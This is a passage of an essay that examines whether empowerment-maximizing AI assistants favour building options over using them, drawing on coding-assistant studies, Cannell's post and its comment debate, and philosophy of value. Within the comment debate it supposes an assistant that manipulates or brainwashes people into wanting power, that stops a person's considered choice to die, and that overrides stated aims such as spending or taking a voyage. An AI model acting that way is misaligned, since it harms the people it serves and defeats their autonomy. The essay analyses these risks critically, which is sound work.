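Ellis and colleagues presented a coding assistant in October 2025 in response to a common complaint that coding assistants begin helpfully but then write parts of the program that the programmer wanted to write differently. Predictable keystrokes have little influence on how a program turns out, so an assistant that writes only those leaves the programmer with the keystrokes that matter.

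To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the text after each cut was. They selected the longest stretch from the cut onward whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write only that stretch. The threshold was 1 in 16 in the version that people used. If the model gave each word or symbol a 90 percent chance, the stretch would be 26 words or symbols long, because $0.9^{26}$ is just above 1/16 and $0.9^{27}$ is below it. A single word or symbol with a 1 in 20 chance would end the stretch before it.

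In simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved far more contest problems with the empowerment assistant than with assistants trained on completions of fixed or random length. The average gain over one such baseline was 192 percent.

Eighteen people then worked on Python problems, for 15 minutes with the empowerment assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. They accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the other model's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. More of them also found its suggestions relevant (61 percent to 39), but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

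The empowerment assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, about 208 per person with an average of 44 characters, while the other model made about 333 with an average of 82. People may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. Brevity can't explain all of the results, because in the simulations an untrained model with even shorter suggestions solved fewer problems.

The study appeared again in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In a summary for general readers, Ellis and colleagues interpret the result to mean that people like assistants that do the easy parts and leave the interesting work to people.

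This is the best evidence so far that people like an assistant with an empowerment objective, but it has almost no bearing on savings or careers. The method models the state of the world as the text of the program. Money, time and health are not part of that state, so the assistant cannot favor actions that help someone keep them. The method also sets the discount factor to zero, so it scores only the influence of the next action and ignores influence over the rest of the session or the person's life.

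The method also doesn't detect which decisions are important, because it stops wherever the text is hard for a language model to predict. It can stop at a variable name that is unpredictable but trivial, and continue past a choice that nearly everyone makes the same way, even if that choice matters a great deal to the person making it.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to assistants that take predictable actions on a person's behalf. Such an assistant would not obviously favor building options over using them. If a woman always transfers money to savings on the first of the month and orders takeout every Friday, it would do both for her. It would fill in the routine forms for both nursing school and the voyage. It would more likely be biased toward her habits, which would be a problem if she wanted to change them.

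### What followed in 2026

Work since then has been mostly theoretical. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the case of the seven switches to prove that an assistant can raise empowerment while blocking every goal, and they apply this proof to the line of assistants that began in 2020. The proof applies most directly to the 2005 measure. By their own analysis, a person who always heads for her goal never touches the switches, so she has no influence when the switches work and the routes are blocked. She has 2 bits of influence when the routes are open. Effective empowerment would therefore favor the open routes in this example.

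The same paper includes a simulation of less contrived cases. Each situation had eight actions and five outcomes, with random probabilities linking actions to outcomes, and every outcome counted as a possible goal. Across 1,000 sets of 50 situations, empowerment ranked about four in five pairs of situations in the same order as a score based on how attainable the goals were. Empowerment and attainable goals therefore often go together, at least where every outcome a person can control is one she might want. Each situation lasted a single step, so the simulation could not test goals that use up later options.

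Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested their prediction that their assistant would ask for confirmation before some irreversible acts. They expect an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment to obey right away instead. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* ran many experiments in simulated grids, but it studied harm to bystanders.

The hovering copilot is the one clear case in which the objective itself kept people from finishing, and it comes from a game whose rounds last seconds. The studies with real people covered 100 rounds of that game and half an hour of assisted coding. A direct test of accumulation bias would follow people for months, with goals that use up money or time, and compare the assistant with one that simply helps with what they ask for. A much simpler first version could use a grid in which some goal squares lock behind the person, to see whether the robot still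 clears the way.

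## Over a long life, do building options and living well come to the same thing?

The conflict between the hovering copilot and its player might fade over decades, because a person with a long life ahead gains more from each option and has longer to use it. Jacob Cannell argued for this view in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an online post about making superhuman AI safe. His argument works well while a person is building toward something, but it fails when she uses what she has built.

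### The case for patience

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that more power helps with nearly any final goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to take similar first steps. Whether someone wants to sail around the world, found a library or have six children, they do better with health, money, knowledge and friends. The best plans for these goals look alike for years and differ only later, and the further ahead people plan, the longer the shared part becomes. If so, an assistant can help any of these people without knowing which goal they have.

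Cannell writes the claim as a limit. With $\gamma$ for the discount factor, it is

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t V(w_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V$ is its value to the person, and $P$ is the power she has in it. The planner $f$ returns the best course of action for whichever sum it receives. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the person cares about distant years almost as much as about this one. Cannell claims that, for a wide class of values though not for all, the best plan for her power and the best plan for her own good then become the same.

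Cannell also argues that people's values change unpredictably and that any error in a model of those values grows with time. A thirty-year-old who does not know what she will want at seventy is wise to prepare for many possible wants, which he regards as equivalent to maximizing her empowerment. An assistant that locked in her present tastes could do lasting harm.

One experiment supports him on the length of the horizon. In a maze built by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a simulated agent could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. An assistant that planned only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the tunnel offered few moves. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved out of the way. A longer horizon helps only when a narrow place leads to further options, because the assistant then counts those too.

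### Would the assistant let her spend?

Several readers objected in the comments under the post, and Cannell replied. Charlie Steiner argued that an assistant whose only goal is a person's power has a reason to oppose her using it, since she might spend it. The assistant would do best by persuading her, or altering her, to want power for its own sake. Steiner compared changes in a person's values to water running downhill. One can still tell where the water in a nearby pond came from, but too many rivers reach the ocean to trace its water back. He thought the pursuit of power was like the ocean, because many different values could lead to it.

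Cannell answered that the assistant has no incentive to change a person's long-term values, because helping her gain power already serves them, whatever they are. It would also have to keep her recognizably the same person, or it would be empowering someone else. He allowed that it might have a reason to change her discount rate to match its own, but thought this a small change. It could be a large change for the woman who wants a year at sea, because an assistant could leave her love of sailing untouched and still make her so patient that she always prefers to go later.

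Steiner also doubted that an assistant maximizing power would preserve the good things that tend to bring it. He compared Cannell's proposal to an older one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that a machine seeking patterns it could newly compress would end up making beautiful music. Steiner replied that music is compressible, but a machine that maximized compressibility would make something else. Similarly, friendship gives a person more power than isolation does, but the most empowering set of acquaintances may not include her friends.

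A second commenter applied the objection to money, arguing that the assistant would aim to have people gather resources, never spend them, and want to live that way. In the commenter's example, the assistant could spend Monday building up wealth to give a person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that she gathers more from Tuesday on. The commenter could not see how the formula would allow the first but rule out the second.

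Cannell agreed that a long-term view favors saving and investing over spending. On brainwashing, he thought a superhuman AI could produce wealth more effectively by itself than by making a person better at producing it. That may be true, but the objective would still reward brainwashing wherever it took little effort. His argument also doesn't address a person who wants to spend the money.

They also disagreed about which values are worth protecting. In the post, Cannell described the values furthest from empowerment as the ones most likely to drift or disappear as people change. The commenter replied that these values determine what the future will be like, so their fragility is a reason to protect them more carefully.

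### How far ahead should it look?

Stephen Zhao questioned Cannell about the assistant's time horizon. If it is too short, the assistant behaves like the hovering copilot, and if it is too long, the assistant never lets people spend their money. A fixed cutoff would cause odd behavior near the cutoff date, and Zhao doubted that a flexible one would be easy to build.

Cannell thought the game was too short to test his claim, and that maximizing empowerment would favor landing if the craft had limited fuel, a crash meant death, and the pilot could live for years after landing. An example with invented numbers supports him. Suppose the pilot has 6 bits of empowerment in each second of flight, 5 in each second on the ground and none after a crash, with fuel for 100 seconds. Ignoring discounting and the time it takes to land, an assistant that adds up empowerment over the next 50 seconds prefers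 hovering, by 300 bits to 250, but one that adds it up over the next 1,000 seconds prefers landing, by 5,000 bits to 600.

In this version, though, landing scores higher because of the years that follow it. If nothing followed, landing would score 0 at every horizon and the assistant would hover until the fuel ran out. Cannell's reply treats landing as a mixed goal, like the language course abroad, and an assistant that maximizes empowerment can handle mixed goals without difficulty.

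Zhao's other examples were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. He argued that at some point people want to commit to a decision and accept what follows, even when this reduces their empowerment. Cannell replied that when people seem to spend power, they are usually converting one kind into another. The submarine trip turns money into knowledge and a good story to share, and an evening out with friends turns money into social ties. He granted that some spending, such as on an expensive meal eaten alone at home, converts into nothing.

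He is right about much ordinary spending. But an assistant that values the trip only for its story, and not for the dive itself, should recommend any cheaper outing that makes an equally good story. It would not help a tourist who wanted to see the ocean floor and tell nobody.

Cannell limited his claim to the long-term part of what people value, which is why the title contains "(almost)". He would cover the short-term part with a learned model of people's wants. But some long-term aims use up options. A woman may spend two decades planning her year at sea, and parents may want a child more steadily than they want anything else. Cannell treats reproduction as the main exception to his account, and accepts that an AI empowering a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction.

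The hardest case in the discussion was a person who decides to end their life after a very long and full one. Cannell thought the assistant should prevent this, and he saw the fact that it would as a strength of his proposal. Another commenter pointed out that several countries permit assisted dying. The underlying disagreement is about whether a person's considered decision can outweigh the options it closes.

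### Options are for choosing from

Savings would help the woman with nearly everything she wants, but that does not settle how much of her life she should devote to saving. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems. Power may make an agent more likely to achieve a goal, but an agent with several goals will not always pursue one at the expense of the rest.

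Economists have a theory of what options are worth to the person who holds them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. They never mind a longer menu, and they may like two menus combined better than either alone. Kreps proved that such people behave as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. In its simplest form, the value of a menu $M$ is

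$$V(M) = \sum_k p_k \max_{x \in M} u_k(x)$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that she will have taste $k$, and $u_k(x)$ is what item $x$ is worth to her if she does.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to want the sea or the mountains next summer. The place she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A menu with one of these places is worth 7 on average and a menu with both is worth 10, so flexibility adds 3. Adding a week in an airport lounge, which is always worth 1 to her, doesn't raise the menu's value because she would never pick it. The empowerment of the menus with one, two and three options is 0, 1 and 1.58 bits, so the lounge adds 0.58 bits. If she already knows she will want the sea, adding the mountains doesn't raise the menu's value in Kreps's sense, but it still adds one bit of empowerment.

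The "max" in the formula stands for the choice she will make later. In Kreps's theory, a menu has value because she will eventually pick from it, so a menu she never picks from is worth nothing.

A longer menu can even make a person worse off. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. A woman who expects to lose her nerve may want a nonrefundable ticket, and Zhao's protesters want the rope for a similar reason.

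Krishna and Sadowski, in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, carried Kreps's idea over to repeated choices between saving and spending, where people do not know how much they will want to spend at each date. A small case of this kind tests Cannell's limit directly. Suppose that in one month out of ten, at random, the woman longs to go to sea, and the voyage would then be worth 100 to her. In other months it would be worth 20. She can go only once, and her monthly discount factor is 0.99. If she waits for a month of longing, the value $W$ of having the voyage still ahead of her satisfies

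$$W = 0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0.99 \times W$$

which gives $W = 91.7$. Waiting another month is therefore worth 0.99 × 91.7, or 90.8. In an ordinary month this beats going, which is worth 20. In a month of longing it does not, so she goes.

Greater patience does not change her plan. At a discount factor of 0.999, waiting is worth 99.0, still less than 100, and the same holds for every discount factor below 1. An assistant that maximizes the sum of her empowerment agrees with her for nine ordinary months on average. When the longing comes, the assistant still prefers to wait if the voyage would leave her with fewer options afterward, as the beach did in the voucher example. Although the two plans match in most months, if she always follows the assistant's plan she never takes the voyage when she longs for it, so she gets nothing, however patient she is.

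### A last date for use

Waiting can also make the voyage better. Suppose her savings grow by 3 percent a year, each year's growth makes the voyage 3 percent better, and she values a voyage next year at 0.99 times the same voyage this year. Each year of waiting then multiplies the voyage's value to her by 1.03 × 0.99, or about 1.02. If she were immortal, she would have no best year to leave, because waiting one more year would always be better. But if she always waited, she would never go.

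Because the woman is mortal, there is a best year for her to sail. Once her chance of dying or becoming too ill to sail within the year rises above about 1.9 percent, she loses more than she gains by waiting another year. The last chance to pursue many aims comes decades before death. People can have children for only part of their lives, and a parent can take a child to the beach for only a few summers before the child would rather go with friends.

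Cannell accepts that death limits how far ahead it makes sense to plan, since a dead person has no empowerment. He expects a well-designed superhuman AI to work on removing that limit, after which people would become even more patient. The woman with growing savings would then lose her only reason to leave.

The assistant also does not share her reason to use the voucher before she dies. A constant yearly risk of death affects the sum in the same way as a lower discount factor, which did not change the preference for keeping the voucher. A known final date gave the assistant no reason to use the voucher rather than let it lapse, so it does not count her dying with her savings intact as a loss.

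### A theorem about the average aim

A mathematical result offers firmer support than Cannell's approximate limit. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues prove what they believe is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward she obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the rewards she might have had. $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better action, and $e$ is about 2.718. For example, if $\beta$ is 10 and $\mathcal{E}$ is 4, the average reward is at least 0.54.

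The inequality gives only a lower bound on average reward, so high effective empowerment guarantees a decent average reward, but someone with low effective empowerment may still do well. A woman who goes straight to the beach she has always wanted has an effective empowerment of 0. The inequality then implies only that her reward is at least 0, and she may be as happy as anyone could be. The theorem therefore gives an assistant no reason to keep her out of a state with few options.

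The proof makes an assumption about what people want. It treats every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the possible states of the world as equally likely, so on average no state is worth more than any other. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for other patterns of wants if it is corrected to favor the states people want more often. To make that correction, a designer would need to know what people usually want, which is part of the knowledge that goal-agnostic assistance is meant to avoid needing.

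The other assumption concerns reachability, and the proof relies on a stronger condition than the one stated. The stated assumption requires only that, under some behavior of the person and the assistant, every state has some chance of being reached from the starting state. The voucher example meets this condition, since a woman who holds the voucher might later be on any of the seven trips. But the first step of the proof, in the paper's appendix, assumes that once the person's habits and the assistant's are fixed, the distant future does not depend on where she is or what she does now. Her present action is then linked to the distant future only because it is evidence of what she wants, which determines where she will keep spending her time.

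The rest of the proof connects this evidence to reward. Her actions can reveal a lot about her aim only if some serve it much better than others, which requires that she be able to get a good deal of reward.

The voucher example does not meet the stronger condition. In that model, a woman who chooses the beach is still there fifty years later, so her choice entirely determines the distant future. Myers and colleagues mention that a world automatically meets the condition if it occasionally resets to a random state, with every state possible. Many games come close to this. Life does too in some respects, since people can earn back money they have spent, but they cannot get back their thirties or return to having had no children. The theorem covers only worlds in which nobody uses anything up for good, so it cannot show that an assistant will be fair to choices that use things up.

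It also does not specify how close to 1 the discount factor must be. The horizon has to be long enough for the effects of present choices to become negligible, and a person may not live that long.

### What an average leaves out

Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over possible aims. Suppose a woman is equally likely to have any of 20 aims, one of which is to spend a year at sea. One plan gives her a 90 percent chance of attaining each of the other 19 aims but no chance of the year at sea, for an average of 85.5 percent. Another plan gives her an 80 percent chance of attaining any of the 20. An assistant that maximizes the average picks the first plan because its average is 5.5 points higher, even though she would have no chance of attaining her aim if it were the year at sea, compared with 80 percent under the second plan.

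The losses also tend to fall on the same people. The assistant helps people whose aims lie in states with many exits as a by-product, because opening the way to such a state also opens the way to much else. People whose aims lie in states with few exits get no such help, so they lose each time the assistant makes the trade. Cannell counts it as a strength of empowerment that it is close to the middle of all possible aims, and Ellis and colleagues justify their objective by saying it favors broadly useful actions that help the most people. Both descriptions can be accurate even if the assistant does badly by someone with an unusual aim.

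More careful training would not fix this, because two people who swapped goals would keep the same scores on the 2005 measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every measure unaffected by such a swap. They also cite a 2022 proof that when machines learn a varied set of skills by maximizing mutual information, the set does not include the best skill for every possible reward.

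It may be impossible to tell which of two positions gives a person more power without knowing her aims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power serves most goals, but shows that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. For example, a nursing license and a skipper's license each allow work that the other does not. Tarsney found the claim a better guide for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, a description that fits the superhuman AI in Cannell's post better than a woman with modest savings.

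Cannell's argument from uncertainty is persuasive while her aim is unknown, because an average over possible aims is then a reasonable guide. The argument weakens as she learns what she wants, and she already knows enough to have asked for a year at sea.

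## Can goals be divided into means and ends?

The charge of accumulation bias seems to depend on separating goals that build options, such as taking a nursing course, from goals that use them up, such as going on a sea voyage. If every goal does some of both, it is hard to say which goals the assistant neglects. Cannell's reply that spending converts one kind of power into another suggests that goals do overlap in this way, and philosophers have developed the idea much further.

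### Goods that people want for two reasons

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon sorts good things by why people want them. People welcome joy and harmless pleasures for their own sake, and nothing comes of these afterward except the enjoyment. They put up with exercise, medical treatment and making money only for the rewards. They love understanding, sight and health both for their own sake and for what they bring. Socrates places justice in this last group, which he calls the "fairest class".

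An empowerment measure counts only what a mixed good leads to, as with the language course abroad. But if Socrates is right that the best goods are mixed, an assistant that maximizes empowerment still has some reason to help with most of what matters to people.

Glaucon also suggests a way to find out what a mixed good is worth in itself. Just people tend to earn honors and gifts, so an observer can't tell whether they care about justice or about the rewards. He therefore imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be wicked and who suffers terribly for it, and asks whether this man is still happier than a successful villain. The test removes the rewards of justice, whereas an empowerment score counts what a good leads to and leaves out its worth in itself.

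### Dewey's ditch

John Dewey thought it was a mistake to judge ends separately from means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his argument with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would reach across is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly. A hungry-looking bear is on the other side. After working out what it would take to get to the lake, she no longer wants to go.

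She could not know whether she wanted to reach the lake until she knew what getting there would require, so the end was not fixed before the means, although it looked that way. Reaching the lake would also have had consequences, including the bear. So for Dewey, every end is also a means to what comes after it, or at least a cause of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in *Theory of Valuation* that it is irrational to settle on an end before finding out what it would require and what it would lead to. In *Means and Ends*, a reply to an essay by Leon Trotsky, Dewey (1938) adds that even the idea of an end is a tool. For example, a man building a house uses his idea of the finished house, which is different from the house itself, to direct the work.

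Deliberation can also change what people care about. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man shopping for a suit usually values durability and a low price over style. This time he needs the suit for interviews that could get him a much better-paid job, so he may decide that style matters more, and he may go on caring about it afterward. Style appeals to him directly and also impresses employers. In Dewey's view, whether it counts as "intrinsic" or "instrumental" depends on how the man regards it at the time.

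This gives some support to goal-agnostic assistance. A machine that had learned the man's old priorities and bought a suit to match them would have bought the wrong one. The woman who wants a year at sea might settle for three months once she finds out what a boat costs, and an assistant that kept pursuing her first request would serve her badly.

The argument gives much less support to an objective that counts only options. Critics objected that Dewey's way of judging things leads to an infinite regress. If the nursing course is good for the job, the job for the salary, the salary for the voyage and the voyage for whatever it leads to, nothing yet makes the series worthwhile. Dewey accepted that judgment has to stop at something a person simply holds dear, although she may question that too on another occasion. He also judged actions by whether people would value the consequences.

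Dewey's reply does not work for an empowerment objective, because the designer can extend the objective's sum over any length of time without including anything that anyone values.

Dewey's argument also doesn't show that people pursue every ordinary goal as a means to something else. Everything people do has consequences, but those consequences aren't always why they do it. A holiday, for example, leads to a flight home and laundry, but people don't take it for the sake of either.

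### Valued for its own sake, but only under conditions

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, explains how a thing can depend on circumstances and still be an end. She separates how people value a thing, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, from where its value comes from, either the thing itself or something outside it. "Intrinsic" describes where value comes from and "instrumental" describes how people value something, so the two are not opposites, though philosophers often treat them that way. The opposite of instrumental value is final value, the value a thing has for its own sake.

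Korsgaard's best-known example, which Tucker discusses in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka protected them better from the weather. Someone might list the coat among the things she has always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. Yet no one would care about coats if people did not feel the cold. Korsgaard says that people value luxurious instruments, such as beautifully enameled frying pans, for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness".

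*On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* (Fletcher, 2008) uses "final" to mean only that a value is not instrumental. The word does not imply that an activity stops there, or that the thing is a basic ingredient of a good life. The year at sea can therefore have final value even though its worth depends on her health and the weather, and even though it will affect every year that follows. Dewey's points about cost and consequence are all compatible with her wanting the year for its own sake.

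Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, finds Korsgaard's scheme helpful but incomplete. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, without valuing it for itself or as a tool. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew of it. Langton sees no reason why a thing cannot be valuable, and valued, in any combination of these ways, so a high value of one kind does not imply a high or low value of another.

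One of her examples is a miser, who foolishly values money for its own sake. An assistant that maximizes empowerment makes a similar mistake, because it treats empowerment as the goal, while people mostly want it for its uses. Some people do value their independence for its own sake. The assistant's objective suits them better, but there may be things even they wouldn't give up for more independence.

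Tucker denies that the mink coat has final value. On Korsgaard's account, the coat has final value partly because it is useful, and it is useful because something else, such as staying warm, has value. But a thing that gets its value from something else's value does not have that value for its own sake. Tucker says the same of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and thinks such objects have sentimental value instead.

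If Tucker is right, fewer objects have final value than Korsgaard thought. The objection applies less to a year at sea, which the woman does not want as a means to something else. Even for the coat, whether we call its value final makes no difference to an empowerment measure, which counts the places she can go without freezing and leaves out whatever makes her refuse the parka.

### When the means are part of the end

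A pianist takes a taxi to a concert hall and plays the notes of a sonata. Both are steps toward performing the sonata. The performance would be the same if she got to the hall another way, but there would be no performance if she didn't play the notes. Philosophers call playing the notes a constitutive means because it is part of the end it serves.

People do not try to reduce the time and effort they spend on constitutive means as they do with other means. The pianist would be glad if her taxi ride took half as long, but she does not want to finish the sonata in half the time. An assistant has to know which steps are constitutive before it can know whether doing them for her would help.

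Dewey's chapter *Educational Values*, from *Democracy and Education*, describes studies as ingredients of a whole and holds that students should at some point enjoy arithmetic, like poetry, for its own sake. A student who never enjoys arithmetic will also get less use out of it later. If so, an assistant that wants to widen a student's options has a reason to make arithmetic enjoyable, but only until more enjoyment stops adding to what the student can do.

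Assistants with empowerment objectives sometimes handle constitutive means well. The robot that clears a hallway lets the person do the walking, and the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues leaves the real choices to the programmer. However, these assistants protect a person's influence over the result, which may not be the part she wants to do herself. For example, the notes of a written sonata are almost entirely predictable, so an assistant built to take over whatever it can predict would offer to play most of them for the pianist.

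### A degree, a friendship, a child and good health

Dewey's claim that goals are both means and ends is easiest to check on particular goals. Each goal below opens some options, closes others and has some value in itself, in proportions that vary widely.

A nursing degree gives a student more choice of jobs and cities, but it takes a few years, the tuition money and the chance to study something else. If she loves anatomy, the lessons may also be worth having for their own sake. Suppose two colleges offer the same license at the same price, and she would enjoy only one of them. Unless the enjoyment helps her learn, an empowerment measure would rank the dull one higher if it finished a month sooner. The measure would also assign little value to the degree for a woman of eighty, because she has few years left to use it, although she may enjoy the lectures as much as any other student.

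Friendship brings help, introductions, a spare room in another city and perhaps someone to sail with, but it also takes up evenings and creates obligations. The value it has in itself is tied to a particular person. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a thing or person can have value for its own sake because of its relations to other things, and a shared history of twenty years seems to be such a relation. A stranger with the same skills and a bigger house would be at least as useful as the old friend, but would not be a replacement. An assistant that counts options would accept the exchange. It would also stop valuing the friendship if the friend fell ill and needed care, just when the woman might think it most important to be there.

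Raising a child closes off more options than a degree or a friendship does, though it also opens some that only parents have. Much of the work is a constitutive means, one that is part of the end itself. Parents want to read bedtime stories to their child, not just to have a grown-up son or daughter later, so a machine that took over every story would free their evenings but give them less of what they wanted. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds a third question to Korsgaard's two, whether a thing is of ultimate concern, so that people have reasons to act on its behalf, or contributes value to something larger. A child is of ultimate concern. When a father gets up at three in the morning to comfort his daughter, his reason is her distress, which even a complete account of his own options and enjoyment would leave out.

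Good health makes nearly every other goal easier to pursue and rules out almost none, though staying healthy takes time and some self-denial. Philosophers disagree about whether it is valuable in itself. Plato's Glaucon counts it among the things people love both for themselves and for what they lead to, while Tucker mentions the view that health is good because it leads to happiness, which would make its value derivative. Whichever view is right, an assistant that maximizes empowerment will usually help people stay healthy. But a runner may decide that one more marathon is worth it even though her doctor says it will ruin her knee. The assistant's objective conflicts with her choice because it counts the damage to her knee but not what the race is worth to her.

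### Two scores for every act

Dewey was right that none of these four goals is purely a means or purely an end. But critics can still make the charge of bias without sorting goals, by scoring each act separately on its effect on a person's options and on its final value. An assistant that maximizes empowerment ranks acts only by their effect on options.

Suppose a woman has a free summer and four ways to spend it. In these invented figures, each extra bit of empowerment is worth one point to her, and final value is in points too:

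| Her summer | Options gained, in bits | Final value | Total worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping certificate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Course in ancient Greek, for pleasure | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Walking holiday with an old friend | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 1 | 1 |

She would choose the holiday first, then Greek, then the certificate. The assistant would rank these three in the opposite order, and both would put staying at home last. Every activity mixes means and ends, but wherever the two disagree about a pair, the assistant prefers the activity that gives her more options and has less final value.

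This pattern does not depend on the figures. Write $O$ for the options score and $F$ for final value, and suppose that she likes more of each when the other stays the same. If the assistant prefers act $a$ while she prefers act $b$, then

$$O(a) > O(b) \quad \text{and} \quad F(a) < F(b)$$

The first inequality holds because the assistant ranks by options. The second holds because otherwise $a$ would give her more options and at least as much final value, so she would prefer it too. An assistant that measured options perfectly would err only toward accumulation, while one that measured them badly would also err in other directions. A person who prefers fewer options, like the traveler who wants a nonrefundable ticket, disagrees with the assistant more often, again because it favors more options for her than she wants.

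Some common accusations against the assistant are wrong under this restatement. It has no general reason to oppose friendship, because friends add to what a person can do. It would help the woman plan her walking holiday if the alternative were staying at home. It need not oppose study for pleasure either, since someone who learns Greek can read books she could not read before. It would object to the Greek only when something else, like the certificate, would add more bits in the same weeks. It also has no categories of useful and useless activities, so it does not block activities for being useless.

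The defense that every goal is partly a means and partly an end fails for a similar reason. If it is true, most acts have an options score above zero, so an assistant will often help with things people want for their own sake. But the ranking still leaves out the value those things have as ends. For example, the assistant helps someone form a friendship without regard to who the friend is, and helps them earn a degree but not enjoy it.

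The harm this does depends on how often the two scores disagree. They may seldom disagree for a healthy student choosing courses, since the courses she enjoys often also give her more options later. They disagree most over acts that have high final value but lower the options score, such as the runner's last marathon or the year at sea.

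## Would such an assistant push people toward wealth, credentials and status?

An assistant that ranks actions by the options they add would probably push most people toward money. It would often push them toward credentials and status too, though less reliably. All three serve so many purposes that the assistant can value them without knowing what a person wants.

Money scores well because people can exchange it for many things and decide later which ones. With $5,000 in the bank, the woman who asked for help with nursing school and a year at sea could pay for a navigation course, some tuition or a long trip. Like the travel voucher, the money also multiplies her other options.

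Credentials give people access to jobs. Suppose a person can now take any of 20 jobs, counting the same job in two cities as two. A license that opens 20 more doubles her options and so adds one bit to her empowerment.

Status brings other people's help. Suppose a person has three acquaintances, and each will do either of two favors or neither, depending on what she asks. She can bring about 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, which gives her 4.75 bits of empowerment. If she became well enough known to ask six people, she would have 9.5 bits.

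Wealth, credentials and status also help a person get more of each other. Money pays for degrees, degrees raise pay, and a good reputation brings job offers. An assistant that adds up empowerment over many years would count these later gains. Credentials and status lose some value if everyone else acquires them, but an assistant that models only one person would miss this.

### Rawls's primary goods

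The philosopher John Rawls built part of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) on a similar observation. He called some things "primary goods" because a rational person wants them whatever else she wants. Among those that society distributes, he listed rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the conditions that let people feel their plans are worth pursuing.

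Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, class or aims. Primary goods give them a reason to prefer one set of rules to another, because each person can assume that a larger share will help with whatever aims she turns out to have. Rawls also used these goods to identify the worst-off members of a society without judging how well anyone's life is going.

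The case for goal-agnostic assistance relies on Rawls's inference from unknown aims to all-purpose means. But Rawls did not claim that more of these goods is better for every actual person. He allowed that once the veil of ignorance lifts, some people may not want more, for religious or other reasons, but he thought it rational to ask for a larger share anyway, since nobody has to accept it. He also thought that beyond some point, great wealth is more likely to hinder than help. And his theory covers fair shares but not how much of her life a person should spend enlarging her own.

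The people in Rawls's thought experiment eventually learn their aims and use primary goods to pursue them. A goal-agnostic assistant keeps choosing as if it didn't know a person's aims, even when she has asked for a year at sea.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods do not serve all aims equally well, because they suit individual plans better than ways of life that depend on a particular kind of community. A higher salary, for example, does little for someone who wants to join a monastery. Rawls later based his list of primary goods more on what people need as free and equal citizens and less on what everyone happens to want. An empowerment objective cannot be based on citizens' needs in this way, because it only counts outcomes and does not represent citizenship or any other role.

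### When a degree or a post closes more than it opens

Some high-status positions lower a person's empowerment score. Suppose a manager's salary gives her 16 ways to spend her money, and her schedule gives her 32 ways to spend her free time. If she can combine these freely, she has 4 + 5 = 9 bits of empowerment. A promotion that gives her 64 ways to spend her money but only 4 ways to spend her free time would lower the total to 6 + 2 = 8 bits. An assistant that counts both kinds of options would advise against the promotion, while one that counts only what she can afford would recommend it.

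Public positions also limit what a person can do. A judge usually has to give up private practice and party politics, and a famous actor can't sit unnoticed in a café. A specialized degree takes years and may prepare a person for only one kind of work.

The prediction therefore depends on which states the assistant counts. Take an eighteen-year-old who is choosing among medicine, a general degree such as history, and an apprenticeship in furniture making. In these invented figures, medicine would open 16 kinds of job to him, the general degree 64 and the apprenticeship 8. Each row of the table adds one more thing to the count, and the scores are in bits:

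| What the assistant counts | Medicine | General degree | Furniture making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of job | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Also what he can afford | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Also how he can use his free time | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Also the objects he can make | 14 | 15 | 17 |

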